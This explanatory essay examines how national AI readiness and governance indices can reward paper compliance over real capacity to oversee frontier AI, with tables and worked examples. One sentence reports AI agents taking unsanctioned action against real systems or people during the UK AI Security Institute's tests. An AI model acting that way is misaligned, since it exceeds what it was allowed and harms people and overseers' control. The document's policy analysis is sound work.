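# Measuring a country's capacity to govern advanced AI without rewarding paper compliance

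## What national AI indices are and how they can reward paperwork

A national AI index compares countries on some aspect of artificial intelligence, usually by giving each a score out of 100 and a rank. Universities, consultancies, media companies and international organisations publish them. Some indices cover research and investment, others how well a government could use AI in its own services, and a few the rules that countries set for AI. Much of what they count is strategies, laws, official bodies and memberships of international groups, which are public and easy to find.

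A government can acquire all of these and still be unable to examine or restrain a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day or an agent that runs on one. Paper compliance means satisfying a requirement or an indicator with documents and formal bodies while practice stays the same. A measure of a country's capacity to govern advanced AI has to avoid rewarding paper compliance. Much of the vocabulary for doing so is older than AI indices and comes from research on corruption, public finance and development aid.

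### Indicators, indices and the people who use them

An indicator is one observable fact or figure that a researcher records for each country, such as whether a duty to report AI incidents is in force. A composite index is a single score made by rescaling several indicators to a common range, weighting them and combining them. The simplest version is a weighted average. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The advantages it lists include that a composite can summarise a subject too broad for any one indicator, and that the public finds one number easier to read than a long table. The drawbacks include that a composite can hide a serious failing in one dimension. An overall score can also hide a high score in one dimension. Egypt scored a perfect 100 on policy capacity but 57.5 overall in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, which the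 British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes, according to *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, from Middle East AI News.

Journalists are the most visible users. *Nigeria tops Africa, ranks 38th globally in AI governance* (Nnamani, 2026), a Nigerian newspaper article, reported the country's place in the second edition of the 135-country *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Lenders and investors read the scores too. The research desk of the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais published Lebanon's readiness score of 34.38 and its rank of 113th. Aid donors have gone further with older governance indicators. Kaufmann and Kraay (2008), in *Governance Indicators*, observed that donors who want to link aid to performance like indicators of formal rules, because anyone can see whether a government has passed the law in question.

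Ministries are the users who matter most for paper compliance because they can change the things the index counts. In *Introduction: The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, Kelley and Simmons (2019) attribute the influence of public ratings mainly to repeated comparison. When a ranking comes out every year, and the press and domestic critics can read it as easily as officials can, governments worry about their own reputation and their country's. Their examples include the World Bank's former Doing Business ranking. In an earlier draft paper, Kelley and Simmons (2015) noted that Rwanda had formed a bureaucracy to manage its profile in such ratings.

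The President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four targets for 2030, including a place among the top 50 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index. The others concern the value of AI software and services, the share of public services that use AI, and the number of research laboratories. None of the four concerns examining or restraining an advanced model. The office of the President of Uzbekistan later credited a one-year rise of 17 places to the approval of the strategy and the creation of a specialised centre under the Ministry of Digital Technologies. The office is an interested party, and ranks also move when other countries' scores change, but its explanation is good evidence that officials believed the index would reward publishing a strategy and setting up a centre.

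The Uzbek programme is more than paperwork. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) reports a total rise of 25 places, to 62nd, as well as $24 million of computing equipment in operation, a new supercomputer that reached 90 percent utilisation within a month, and specialised courses for more than 3,000 civil servants. The country's 2025 scores are still uneven. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* gives 80.5 for policy and strategy and 39.61 for resilience. A ranking can lead a government both to make real investments and to produce documents, and a single number does not distinguish between the two.

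### From a legal text to a result

Governance researchers distinguish de jure indicators, which record what is written in laws or official documents, from de facto indicators, which record what people do in practice. Kaufmann and Kraay treat these as the two ends of a continuum that runs from formal rules to the outcomes citizens care about, with the mere existence of an agency close to the rules end.

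Their corruption example shows why that placement makes sense. In 2006 the Global Integrity Index, an expert survey of laws and their enforcement, covered 41 countries. All 41 outlawed taking bribes, and all but three had an anti-corruption commission or a similar body. Indicators on which nearly every country gets full marks cannot distinguish between two of the countries surveyed, the United States, which ranked 23rd of 207 countries on a separate measure of control of corruption, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked 200th.

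For AI, it helps to divide the continuum into five levels of evidence: text, body, resources, activity and result. Suppose a country passes a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, such as a model helping an intruder get into a hospital's network.

| Level | What an assessor would look for | What the country could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A law that obliges developers to report serious incidents | Anyone to send the reports to |
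| Body | An office with the task of receiving reports | Staff and money |
| Resources | Investigators who understand the systems, and a budget to pay them | Any reports, or any work on them |
| Activity | Reports that the office has received, investigated and acted on | Any effect on safety |
| Result | Less harm from AI incidents | Proof that the office was the cause |

Each level is stronger evidence of capacity than the one before, but harder to observe. Staff numbers may be listed in a budget annex. The number of reports is hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that systems are safe or that developers aren't reporting, and an office that starts to work well may increase the count. Harm depends on much besides the office. Activity will often be the highest level that an annual index can measure with confidence. Adams and colleagues cover part of this range by checking whether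 the AI policies they assess have an implementing body, a budget and monitoring. They found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases with an active framework.

Which levels an index measures can reverse a ranking. Suppose country A has the reporting law and has founded the office, but has hired nobody. Country B has no AI law or AI office, but its cybersecurity agency has a trained incident team that already investigates AI failures that companies report voluntarily, so B is the country that could respond to a new failure right away. An index that records only text and body scores A at 100 and B at zero. If neither country has proof of reduced harm, an index that weights all five levels equally scores both at 40.

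### Three tests of validity

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its producers say it does. It takes three forms, and an index can have one but lack another.

A valid score has to measure the right thing, which requires a settled definition. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, Kurtz and Schrank criticised Kaufmann and his co-authors for abandoning their own definition of the rule of law as respect for the rules that govern interactions between citizens and the state. With AI, the problem often begins when people other than a score's producers use it. Adams and colleagues assess national governance from a human-rights standpoint and do not directly assess AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. A reader who sees the headline "38th globally in AI governance" cannot tell from it whether Nigeria could evaluate a frontier model, because the index was not designed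 to measure that.

A score should also agree with other measures of the same thing. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five leading indices of AI and digital readiness and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so one index accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in another. Adding two governance indices lowered the average to 0.33. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the indices cover different countries and years and several are meant to measure different things. But the innovation and research components of six indices, which are meant to measure similar things, correlated at only 0.58.

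Indices can also agree closely without being accurate. The Oxford Insights index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index correlate at 0.93, but both scores rise with national income in Levy Yeyati's regressions, so part of the agreement may reflect wealth. Kaufmann and Kraay point out that expert ratings in general can also match closely because one group of experts reproduces another's assessments, including the mistakes.

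The hardest test of an AI oversight index is whether high-scoring countries later handle incidents better than low-scoring ones. Elections offer a rough analogue. Kaufmann and Kraay compared household survey answers about whether a country's elections were free and fair with two sets of Global Integrity scores. The scores for electoral rules were close to 100 almost everywhere, and their correlation with the survey answers was slightly negative. The scores for how the same institutions worked in practice had a correlation of 0.46 with the answers. The comparison covered a few dozen countries and didn't test forecasts, and a correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Still, it is fairly clear evidence for scoring how rules work in practice rather than what they say.

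### How institutions come to look right and do little

A government can end up like country A without intending to deceive anyone. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) describe this process as isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations. Organisations copy the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere and gain legitimacy from the resemblance, without acquiring the function. They argue that a ministry can earn legitimacy either by showing results or by pointing to a policy that international experts regard as best practice. Results take years and may never come. If donors and superiors accept the policy as readily as they would accept results, copying is the sensible strategy for the ministry, and its officials do best by following the rules and not experimenting.

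In the Solomon Islands, an international assistance mission paid for a modern courthouse, which the justice system used twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique reformed its public finances and scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on the donors' own assessment, but it averaged a B on the parts that reflect changes in form and a C on the parts that reflect practice. In rural areas of several Indian states, researchers found 48 percent of teachers absent in 1996. They returned in 2008, after a national programme had expanded budgets, hiring and training, and their preliminary figure was again 48 percent. The Indian case is a warning for the levels of evidence, because the resources were real but the activity, teachers turning up to teach, did not increase.

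Pritchett and colleagues chose these cases from places they knew well, so the cases show that an institution can have the right form without performing its function, but not how often this happens. Their cross-country data show state capability improving very slowly in many poor countries, which is consistent with their theory but also with several others. The direct evidence for AI is more limited. Levy Yeyati describes, as anecdotal evidence, Latin American governments that published AI strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in readiness indices despite having negligible budgets to carry them out.

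According to the same research, however, different organisational forms can deliver the same performance. The Dutch school system, for example, is far less centralised than those of most rich countries, and its pupils do at least as well as the rich-country average. An AI index that gives points for a body with "AI safety" in its name will not credit a country for doing the same testing inside a standards laboratory or a cybersecurity agency. It may even encourage that country to set up a second body it does not need.

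Rankings strengthen these incentives in ways that two rules of thumb describe. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight decision-makers put on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it was meant to track. The incident office illustrates both. Before any index counts such offices, mostly governments that care about AI incidents will open one, so having an office is a fair sign of seriousness. Once a country's rank depends on it, governments that don't care open offices too, and having one is no longer a good sign of seriousness, even though nothing has changed in the countries that were already serious. Kaufmann and Kraay likewise warned donors about "teaching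 to the test" and, at worst, a "reform illusion" in which a government changes a rule only to show progress on the indicator.

### Why laws still belong in the measure

De jure indicators are still useful. They are cheap to collect, because one lawyer with the statute book can answer questions that would otherwise need a survey or a visit, and outsiders can check the answers. They are also comparable across countries. A duty to report incidents within a fixed number of days means much the same in two countries, while a rating of three out of five for "quality of oversight" may not. Governments can also act on the results. A minister who learns that the country has no reporting duty knows what to do about it, but would have little to go on if told only that experts think poorly of the country's oversight. Kaufmann and Kraay count this difficulty of tracing a score back to a particular policy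 among the main weaknesses of outcome indicators.

The advantages of rule indicators are smaller than they look. Coding a law takes judgement because statutes can conflict. In Kenya in 2007, an official secrecy act threatened to undermine a constitutional right to information, so a researcher could not simply record that the right existed. A list of laws also does not show which of them matters most for the outcome. Kaufmann and Kraay therefore recommend using rule indicators only together with outcome indicators.

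A stronger reason to keep them for AI is that a government often needs a law before it can act. An office with excellent engineers but no legal powers can examine a model only if the developer agrees, and it can request changes but not compel them. So the absence of a legal power is usually better evidence of a country's capacity than its presence. If no statute lets anyone in the government demand information from a developer, the assessor knows that the government cannot force a developer to provide it. If such a statute exists, the assessor still has to find out whether anyone has used it.

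## Defining the capacity to be measured

Oversight capacity is a state's ability to learn what frontier AI systems can do, judge the risk, compel changes and respond to incidents, assuming its government wants to. It differs from a country's readiness to use AI. A country can have fast networks and a thriving AI industry but no officials who can tell whether a new model is dangerous.

Two careful assessors who start from different definitions will score the same country differently. Political scientists have argued for decades about how to define and measure state capacity, and the designer of an AI index faces many of the same choices.

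### What the state-capacity literature offers

In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He compared four ways of measuring it: procedures, capacity, outputs and bureaucratic autonomy.

Procedural measures describe how a bureaucracy works, such as whether it hires on merit and what expertise it requires. For AI, an assessor would check whether an evaluation office recruits engineers through open competition and follows a written testing protocol. Fukuyama objected that a merit-based bureaucracy can still be very poor at getting things done, and that hiring on merit does not ensure that officials update their skills as technology changes. Outdated skills are a bigger problem in AI than in most fields, because an evaluator who stopped learning two years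 ago would test for the wrong dangers.

Measures of capacity in Fukuyama's narrower sense cover resources and the professional training of officials. Researchers most often use tax revenue as a share of national income. The counterparts for AI are an oversight budget, computing power and people who can run evaluations.

Output measures use results such as literacy or health, and for AI they might include the number of serious incidents. Fukuyama rejected them, mainly because society produces these results together with the state. A country where few companies use AI agents would have few incidents whatever its regulators did. Others would still judge a state by what it produces, including Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, according to the World Bank blog post *How can we measure state capacity?* For AI, separating activity from results settles much of this dispute. The tests an office completes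 and the orders it issues belong in the score, and harm figures are better kept for checking the score afterwards.

Autonomy is the freedom that political leaders leave to the bureaucracy. Fukuyama argued that both extremes are bad: officials whom politicians micromanage cannot use their judgement, while fully autonomous ones set their own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did before the world wars. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity, since skilled officials can make good use of more freedom. An assessor could ask whether an AI institute may publish an unwelcome test result without clearance from the ministry that seeks AI investment. More independence should not always earn a higher score, because an untrained office with wide discretion may do worse than one that follows strict rules.

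Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government intended. Nobody can observe this link directly, so they propose measuring the resources that strengthen it: revenue, the quality of officials and information. They would multiply these resources instead of adding them, because a state that knows nothing about its territory cannot spend its revenue well. The same applies to AI, where a large evaluation budget does not make up for having no access to models. Lindvall and Teorell accept that a state can have resources without using them effectively, as the Indian schools showed.

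*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) uses 21 indicators from 1960 to 2015 to estimate state capacity statistically, as a hidden variable that explains why the indicators move together. The paper distinguishes three dimensions in theory (raising revenue, coercion and administration), but only a model with a single dimension gave stable results. This suggests that an AI oversight index may mostly measure how well a state is run in general. Nobody can yet do the same analysis for AI oversight, because government offices that test frontier models date only from 2023.

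A general score can miss the few offices that AI oversight depends on. Fukuyama cites research that measured more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately, because Brazil has "islands of excellence" that a national average would hide. For AI, the most workable approach is to record the resources for each oversight task separately, then look for activity that shows they are being used.

### The four tasks of oversight

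In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for building this ability inside government. They wanted governments to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems continuously, because ad hoc meetings with experts were too slow. They expected in-house work to make governments less dependent on third parties and to create a group of public servants who could analyse advanced technology. Their proposal was mostly about information, but oversight of frontier AI also requires the power to act. Oversight divides into four tasks, and a government can appear to perform each of them without doing so.

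| Task | What the ability looks like | What its imitation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain access and information | Officials can examine models before release and demand the developer's records | An agreement under which the developer chooses what to show |
| Judge risk independently | Staff design and run their own tests, and can contradict the developer | An office that receives the developer's safety report and files it |
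| Compel or restrict | An authority can order a change, a delay or a withdrawal, and can enforce the order | Voluntary guidelines, or a legal power that no office has the staff to use |
| Respond to incidents | A team receives reports, finds the cause, warns others and gets the system fixed or stopped | A reporting form, or an emergency plan that nobody has rehearsed |

Governments now need more access than they did in 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would not seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper, points out that when companies use their most capable systems in-house, for instance to speed up AI research, no outsider can scrutinise those choices. Customers also see released models only with their safeguards switched on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026)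 describes a joint British and American government assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. For comparison, the testers ran American models with system-level safeguards disabled, to measure the most those models could do.

Access is of little use to officials who cannot interpret what they receive. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives the example of Basel II, international banking rules that required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. The banks complied, but regulators lacked the technical ability to tell whether the models worked, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a distinction between interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a credible conversation with specialists, and contributory expertise, which is enough to do their work. It argues that AI governance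 relies on interactional expertise, which starts to become inadequate with the most opaque systems. An assessor should therefore find out whether an office's staff have built or tested models themselves.

The government bodies with the most expertise often lack the power to compel. AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and research their risks, cannot compel access or action, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their findings, and only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. An institute without powers can still be part of a capable state if a regulator with powers reads its findings and acts on them, so the assessor has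 to trace how a finding could lead to an order.

A state can also lose this power without changing any law. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. If a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an order to that developer will not bring back the copies.

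Schwab and colleagues found that duties to report incidents rely on channels that governments built for other purposes. These channels can work well if they cover the right incidents, but some of those incidents start within government itself. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during the institute's own tests.

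*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) divides the subject differently, into six technical capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring. Most of these support the first two tasks. Security, for example, matters because a developer has good reason to withhold an unreleased model from an office that could leak it. But a state could be strong in all six and still have no legal power to stop a release, so the definition needs to include compulsion separately.

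### Whose capacity it is

A state that hosts frontier developers can do things that other states cannot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives such a state the aim of knowing about and assessing every frontier training run on its territory or by companies based there. A state that only uses the models must govern products built abroad by companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "it cannot license or tax". It can still refuse to buy a model, restrict its use at home, or test one whose weights anyone can download.

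It is better for an index to score all states on one scale, and show hosts and users as separate groups, than to grade user states against what is possible for them. Grading them that way would help their governments plan, but a well-organised user state would score 100, which would mislead anyone who wants to know which states could stop a dangerous model. The grouping needs a date and a threshold because a country can move from one group to the other. Schwab and colleagues asked whether any developer headquartered in a jurisdiction had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model above the frontier line in California's 2025 law, 10²⁶ computing operations. By their estimates, no developer in France or Canada had, although Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there.

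European Union members are hard to score individually because they share a regulator. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest. Giving all 27 members full credit for the AI Office would count it 27 times, but giving them none would make their residents look unprotected. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) includes the EU as a supranational comparator alongside seven countries. An index can likewise list the EU separately, score each member only on its own staff and powers, and note that the member also has the EU's protection.

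In the United States, individual states hold some of the relevant powers. California has a law on frontier developers, but people who commented on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) questioned whether the state's government had the technical expertise to regulate AI. Assessors should count these powers in a national score, but should not assume that federal experts are available to enforce them.

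Small states will often borrow capacity from allies or contractors. Whittlestone and Clark accepted subcontracting as long as government sets the objectives and keeps the core infrastructure, such as datasets and search tools. The arrangement should also be able to continue when the state and its provider disagree. In June 2026 the US government required export licences for two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The index should give credit for borrowed capacity, but mark it as borrowed and record who could withdraw it.

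A measure of a state's capacity to govern AI should count companies' expertise only to the extent that the state can draw on it, for instance through a legal duty to hand over test results, and has staff who can check those results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a readiness assessment of 24 countries, counts actions by businesses and research institutions as well as governments. It also uses the documents that companies publish with their models as evidence of safety testing. This is a reasonable way to describe a country's whole AI sector, but as a measure of oversight it would credit a government with the skills of the companies that government is supposed to restrain.

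### Capacity, willingness and the quality of policy

A government may be able to restrain a developer and choose not to. Fukuyama makes the same point about taxes. The United States showed in the two world wars that it could collect far more than it does in peacetime, so its usual tax rate reflects a choice as well as an ability. Barnett allows for this distinction in his definition by asking whether governments could impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe the risks were unacceptable.

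The distinction between willingness and capacity matters because willingness can change with an election or a frightening incident, while a team of evaluators takes years to build. Some measures combine the two, including an indicator in the World Internet Conference assessment that covers resources, "willingness to govern" and the capacity to implement. Only seven of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements on this indicator, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 17 lack money, will or ability.

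Capacity is also separate from the quality of the policy. A government that quickly and effectively blocks a harmless model has shown capacity but made a poor decision. Oversight capacity includes estimating how dangerous a model is, but not deciding how much danger to accept in return for the benefits. That decision is policy, and an index that scored it would reward governments for sharing its designers' preferences.

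A sceptic could object that outsiders cannot tell whether a government is unable to act or has chosen not to. Suppose a state has had the power to delay model releases for three years but has never used it. It may lack staff who could build a case, fear losing investment, or have examined every release and found the risk acceptable. In all three cases, the public record would show no orders. Hanson and Sigman raise this problem with measuring capacity by its effects on society, because that approach can confuse a decision not to use power with an inability to use it.

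The number of orders is the same in all these cases, but other evidence differs. A state without capacity has no evaluators, no procedure for issuing an order and perhaps no access to the models. A state without the will may have all of these, along with recommendations from its own experts that ministers ignored. If officials examined the releases and accepted the risk, there should be test results and written reasons. An assessor can ask for these documents, watch an exercise involving a hypothetical dangerous model, or look at how the same authority regulates banks or medicines. They can also study occasions when the will was plainly present. The American order of June 2026, for example, rested on export controls, which a list of AI laws would have missed. However, the order does not show how well officials had judged the risk.

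Some cases remain hard to classify. A government may depend so heavily on a developer's systems that it would never be willing to restrict them, and Barnett counts both social dependence and company influence among the ways states could lose the option of restraint. Lindvall and Teorell would call this a lack of autonomy, meaning that outside forces control the state. They distinguish autonomy from capacity, and an index can also record the two separately. Long unwillingness also turns into incapacity, because a government that does not care about oversight stops hiring for it. A low score is then correct, whatever the original cause. Where the documents are secret and no exercise has taken place, the assessor should record the power as untested rather than guess at full marks or zero.

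## How the main AI readiness and governance indices are built

Ministers and journalists read the leading AI indices as measures of how well a country governs AI, though none was designed to measure oversight capacity. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviewed nine indices and found that most cover either AI development and adoption or AI governance, ethics and democratic values.

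### What each index covers

Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index covers the most countries. Its editions up to 2024 measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) chose a broader question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Its six pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. They mostly measure readiness to adopt AI. The resilience pillar comes closest to measuring oversight because it includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security, but it also covers AI's social, economic and environmental effects.

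The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index assesses how well an economy can adapt to AI. It is the simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from eight organisations, including the World Bank and the World Economic Forum, and few of the indicators are about AI. A country's fixed telephone lines, the reliability of its postal service and its average tariff all affect its score.

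Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the media company Tortoise's Global AI Index both measure the strength of a country's AI sector, using indicators such as research papers, patents, large models and private investment. A country's size strongly affects such measures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), Stanford's account of its method, notes that smaller countries such as Singapore lead once the indicators are adjusted for population. Tortoise combines absolute and relative measures in one score. Stanford's index also has a "Responsible AI" pillar, but all six of its indicators count submissions to academic conferences, so a country earns those points when its researchers write about responsible AI, whatever its government does.

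Four other instruments deal more directly with policy. The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), published in February 2026, tracks how far governments have implemented the OECD's Recommendation on AI. It follows the Recommendation's five policy areas: research investment, the wider AI ecosystem, the governance and policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international cooperation. Its 28 indicators are all specific to AI, so it does not rely on telephone lines as the IMF's index does. Levy Yeyati describes the AGILE Index as having separate pillars for AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. It is based on the principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development. That is a sensible policy aim, but a country with a small AI sector may still need to examine a powerful model built abroad.

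UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology examines how prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and produces a country report rather than a rank. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, rates countries' AI policies against human rights and democratic standards. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) treats the fact that many countries have carried out UNESCO's assessment as a sign of progress on the Recommendation. The assessment may well help a government find its weaknesses, but completing it doesn't correct them.

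| Index and edition | Subject | Countries | Indicators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Government's ability to use AI for public benefit | 195 | 69 | Desk research and other organisations' indices (as of the 2024 edition) |
| IMF, 2023 | Economy's ability to adapt to AI | 174 | 28 | Statistics and opinion surveys from eight organisations |
| Stanford, 2024 | Strength of the AI sector | 36 | 42 | Counts of papers, models, investment and jobs |
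| Tortoise, 2024 | AI investment, innovation and implementation | 83 | 122 | Absolute and relative measures of the AI sector |
| OECD.AI, 2026 | Implementation of the OECD Recommendation | OECD members | 28 | The OECD's AI policy database and new metrics |
| AGILE, 2025 | AI governance in relation to AI development | 40 | 43 | Policy documents and other sources |
| UNESCO | Readiness to apply UNESCO's ethics Recommendation | Those that take part | No overall score | National assessments |
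| CAIDP, 2025 | AI policy by democratic standards | 80 | 12 | Experts' narrative country reports |

### How much of the governance part is paper

Puerta Pereira's review describes the indicators behind five of these indices in enough detail to sort them by level of evidence. The count below covers only the governance part of each index. For Oxford Insights, it uses the 2024 edition's dimensions for vision and for governance and ethics, because the 2025 report defines its pillars but doesn't list the 69 indicators. For Tortoise, it uses the five measures that the review summarises under operating environment and government strategy. Every CAIDP metric counts as governance.

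| Index | Governance indicators | Texts and bodies | Resources, activity or results | General ratings and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2024 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| IMF, 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stanford, 2024 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tortoise, 2024 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CAIDP, 2025 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 16 | 5 | 7 |

Of the 28 indicators, 16 record a text or a body, such as a national AI strategy, a data protection law or an independent oversight agency. Only five go further towards measuring practice, and two of those are weak evidence of it. Stanford counts how often legislators mention AI, which they can do without acting on it. Tortoise looks at spending commitments, which a government can make without spending the money. The other three are CAIDP's judgements of whether a country has implemented the OECD principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights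 and the UNESCO Recommendation. None of the 28 records how many evaluators a government employs, which models they have tested or what orders an authority has issued to a developer.

CAIDP gives a country one point for each metric it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and nothing for the rest. A government that had signed every declaration, written every goal into policy and created the agency, but implemented none of the three instruments, would still score 9 out of 12.

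The IMF's two governance indicators have a different weakness, which is that a well-run state with nobody who understands frontier models could do very well on both. One is a World Economic Forum rating of how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business models, and the other combines general ratings of government effectiveness and of citizens' voice. They partly reflect practice, and a government could not raise them just by publishing an AI strategy.

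Another assessor might sort some of these indicators differently. For example, counting CAIDP's metrics on a process for public participation and the availability of policy documents as activity would change the totals to 14 and 7. The count also weights every indicator equally, which the indices do not. It is a rough guide to what their producers look for, which is mostly documents and institutions.

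The newer editions are harder to classify. AGILE has a separate pillar for effectiveness, which distinguishes governance instruments from how well they work. Oxford Insights' new governance pillar largely measures whether a government has clear principles and promotes them through its own practices and structures. In the resilience pillar, Kenya scores 70.74 and ranks 18th in the world, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Iida and colleagues note that Kenya is the only sub-Saharan member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They do not say that membership produced the score, but a reader who wants to know whether Kenya can test a frontier model should check whether it did before relying on the score.

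### How Egypt reached 100

Egypt scores a perfect 100 for policy capacity, as do the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia. Iida and colleagues define this pillar as how well a government can design and implement effective AI policies that follow a clear national vision. The government must show its commitment by assigning resources to that vision and cooperating internationally. Egypt fits at least the first part of this definition well, since it published an AI strategy in 2020 and a new version in 2025.

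The report's rankings give one score per pillar, with no breakdown by indicator. Of the 195 policy capacity scores, all but three are whole or half numbers, and 18 countries score zero while 11 score 15.5. The AI infrastructure scores take almost any value, such as Egypt's 47.71. The most likely explanation is that researchers score policy capacity by awarding fixed numbers of points for a short list of findings, such as whether a strategy exists or whether it has funding. Egypt's policy capacity score of 100 would then mean that it passed every check.

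Egypt's score on this pillar would not mean that it makes AI policy as well as any country in the world. Japan scores 70 on the same pillar and Switzerland 39, while Nigeria and Finland tie at 80.5. Under the levels of evidence, a national vision counts as a text, and international cooperation is often just membership of a body. Assigned resources are stronger evidence if someone has checked that the money exists. The definition also mentions implementation, which would count as activity, but the signs of commitment it lists are funding and cooperation.

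Egypt's overall rank is much lower because policy capacity contributes little to the total. The pillar and overall scores of ten countries, from the United States to Peru, fit weights of 10 percent each for policy capacity and resilience, 15 percent each for governance and public sector adoption, and 25 percent each for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion. Those weights give Egypt a total of about 59.1 points in the January 2026 version, 10 of them from policy capacity. Egypt scores below 50 on both of the pillars weighted at 25 percent.

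Even at ten percent of the total score, policy capacity can noticeably change a country's rank. If Egypt had scored 50 for policy capacity, which is about the world average, and every other score had stayed the same, it would have ranked about 64th instead of 52nd. Scores in the middle of the table are so close that a strategy, a funding line and some international agreements can raise a country by about a dozen places.

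Prabhakar and colleagues use a more traceable method in their eight-jurisdiction comparison. They tie every sub-score to the legal or policy provision that supports it, and record missing evidence and the cutoff date. Readers who doubt a score can therefore check it against the provision. The comparison is explicitly limited to what policies provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement.

### What a new method does to a rank

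China rose from 23rd in the 2024 Oxford Insights index to 8th in 2025. Between editions, Oxford Insights changed the research question, replaced three equally weighted pillars with six, and increased the number of indicators from about 40 to 69. Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise to a growing evidence base, including its research output and the performance of models such as DeepSeek. They add that limited transparency makes China hard to measure from outside, so its true position is probably higher.

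Those explanations may be right, but the two ranks alone don't show how much of the difference comes from China and how much from the index. China's lowest pillar score in 2025, 49.02, is for public sector adoption, the pillar closest to the old question about public services. Its score for development and diffusion, which carries more weight, is the second highest in the world. To measure how much China changed, Oxford Insights would have to score the 2024 data by the 2025 method and compare the results with the 2025 scores. Spain's rise from 31st to 13th and Jamaica's from 122nd to 99th need the same check.

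Ranks also changed within the 2025 edition. Oxford Insights published it in December 2025, then replaced it in January 2026 because the first version contained "incorrect scores and rankings". By then the press had reported the December ranks. Compared with those in Cruz (2025), *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, the January version moved China from 6th to 8th, South Korea from 8th to 5th, Taiwan from 26th to 31st and the Philippines from 49th to 43rd. Lebanon fell from 113th, the rank Credit Libanais published, to 117th, while Egypt slipped only from 51st to 52nd.

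The January report still describes the Philippines as rising seven places, which matches its old rank of 49th. The new rank would make it a rise of 13. Corrections to this index are not unusual. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) also issued a second version of *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*, with minor corrections, two weeks after the first. Anyone who uses these ranks should record the version as well as the year, and should be cautious about interpreting a move of five or six places.

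### What agreement between indices can show

Levy Yeyati reports low average correlations among five AI and digital indices, and also after adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, but the correlations differ greatly between pairs of indices.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 |
| Oxford Insights and AGILE | 0.50 |
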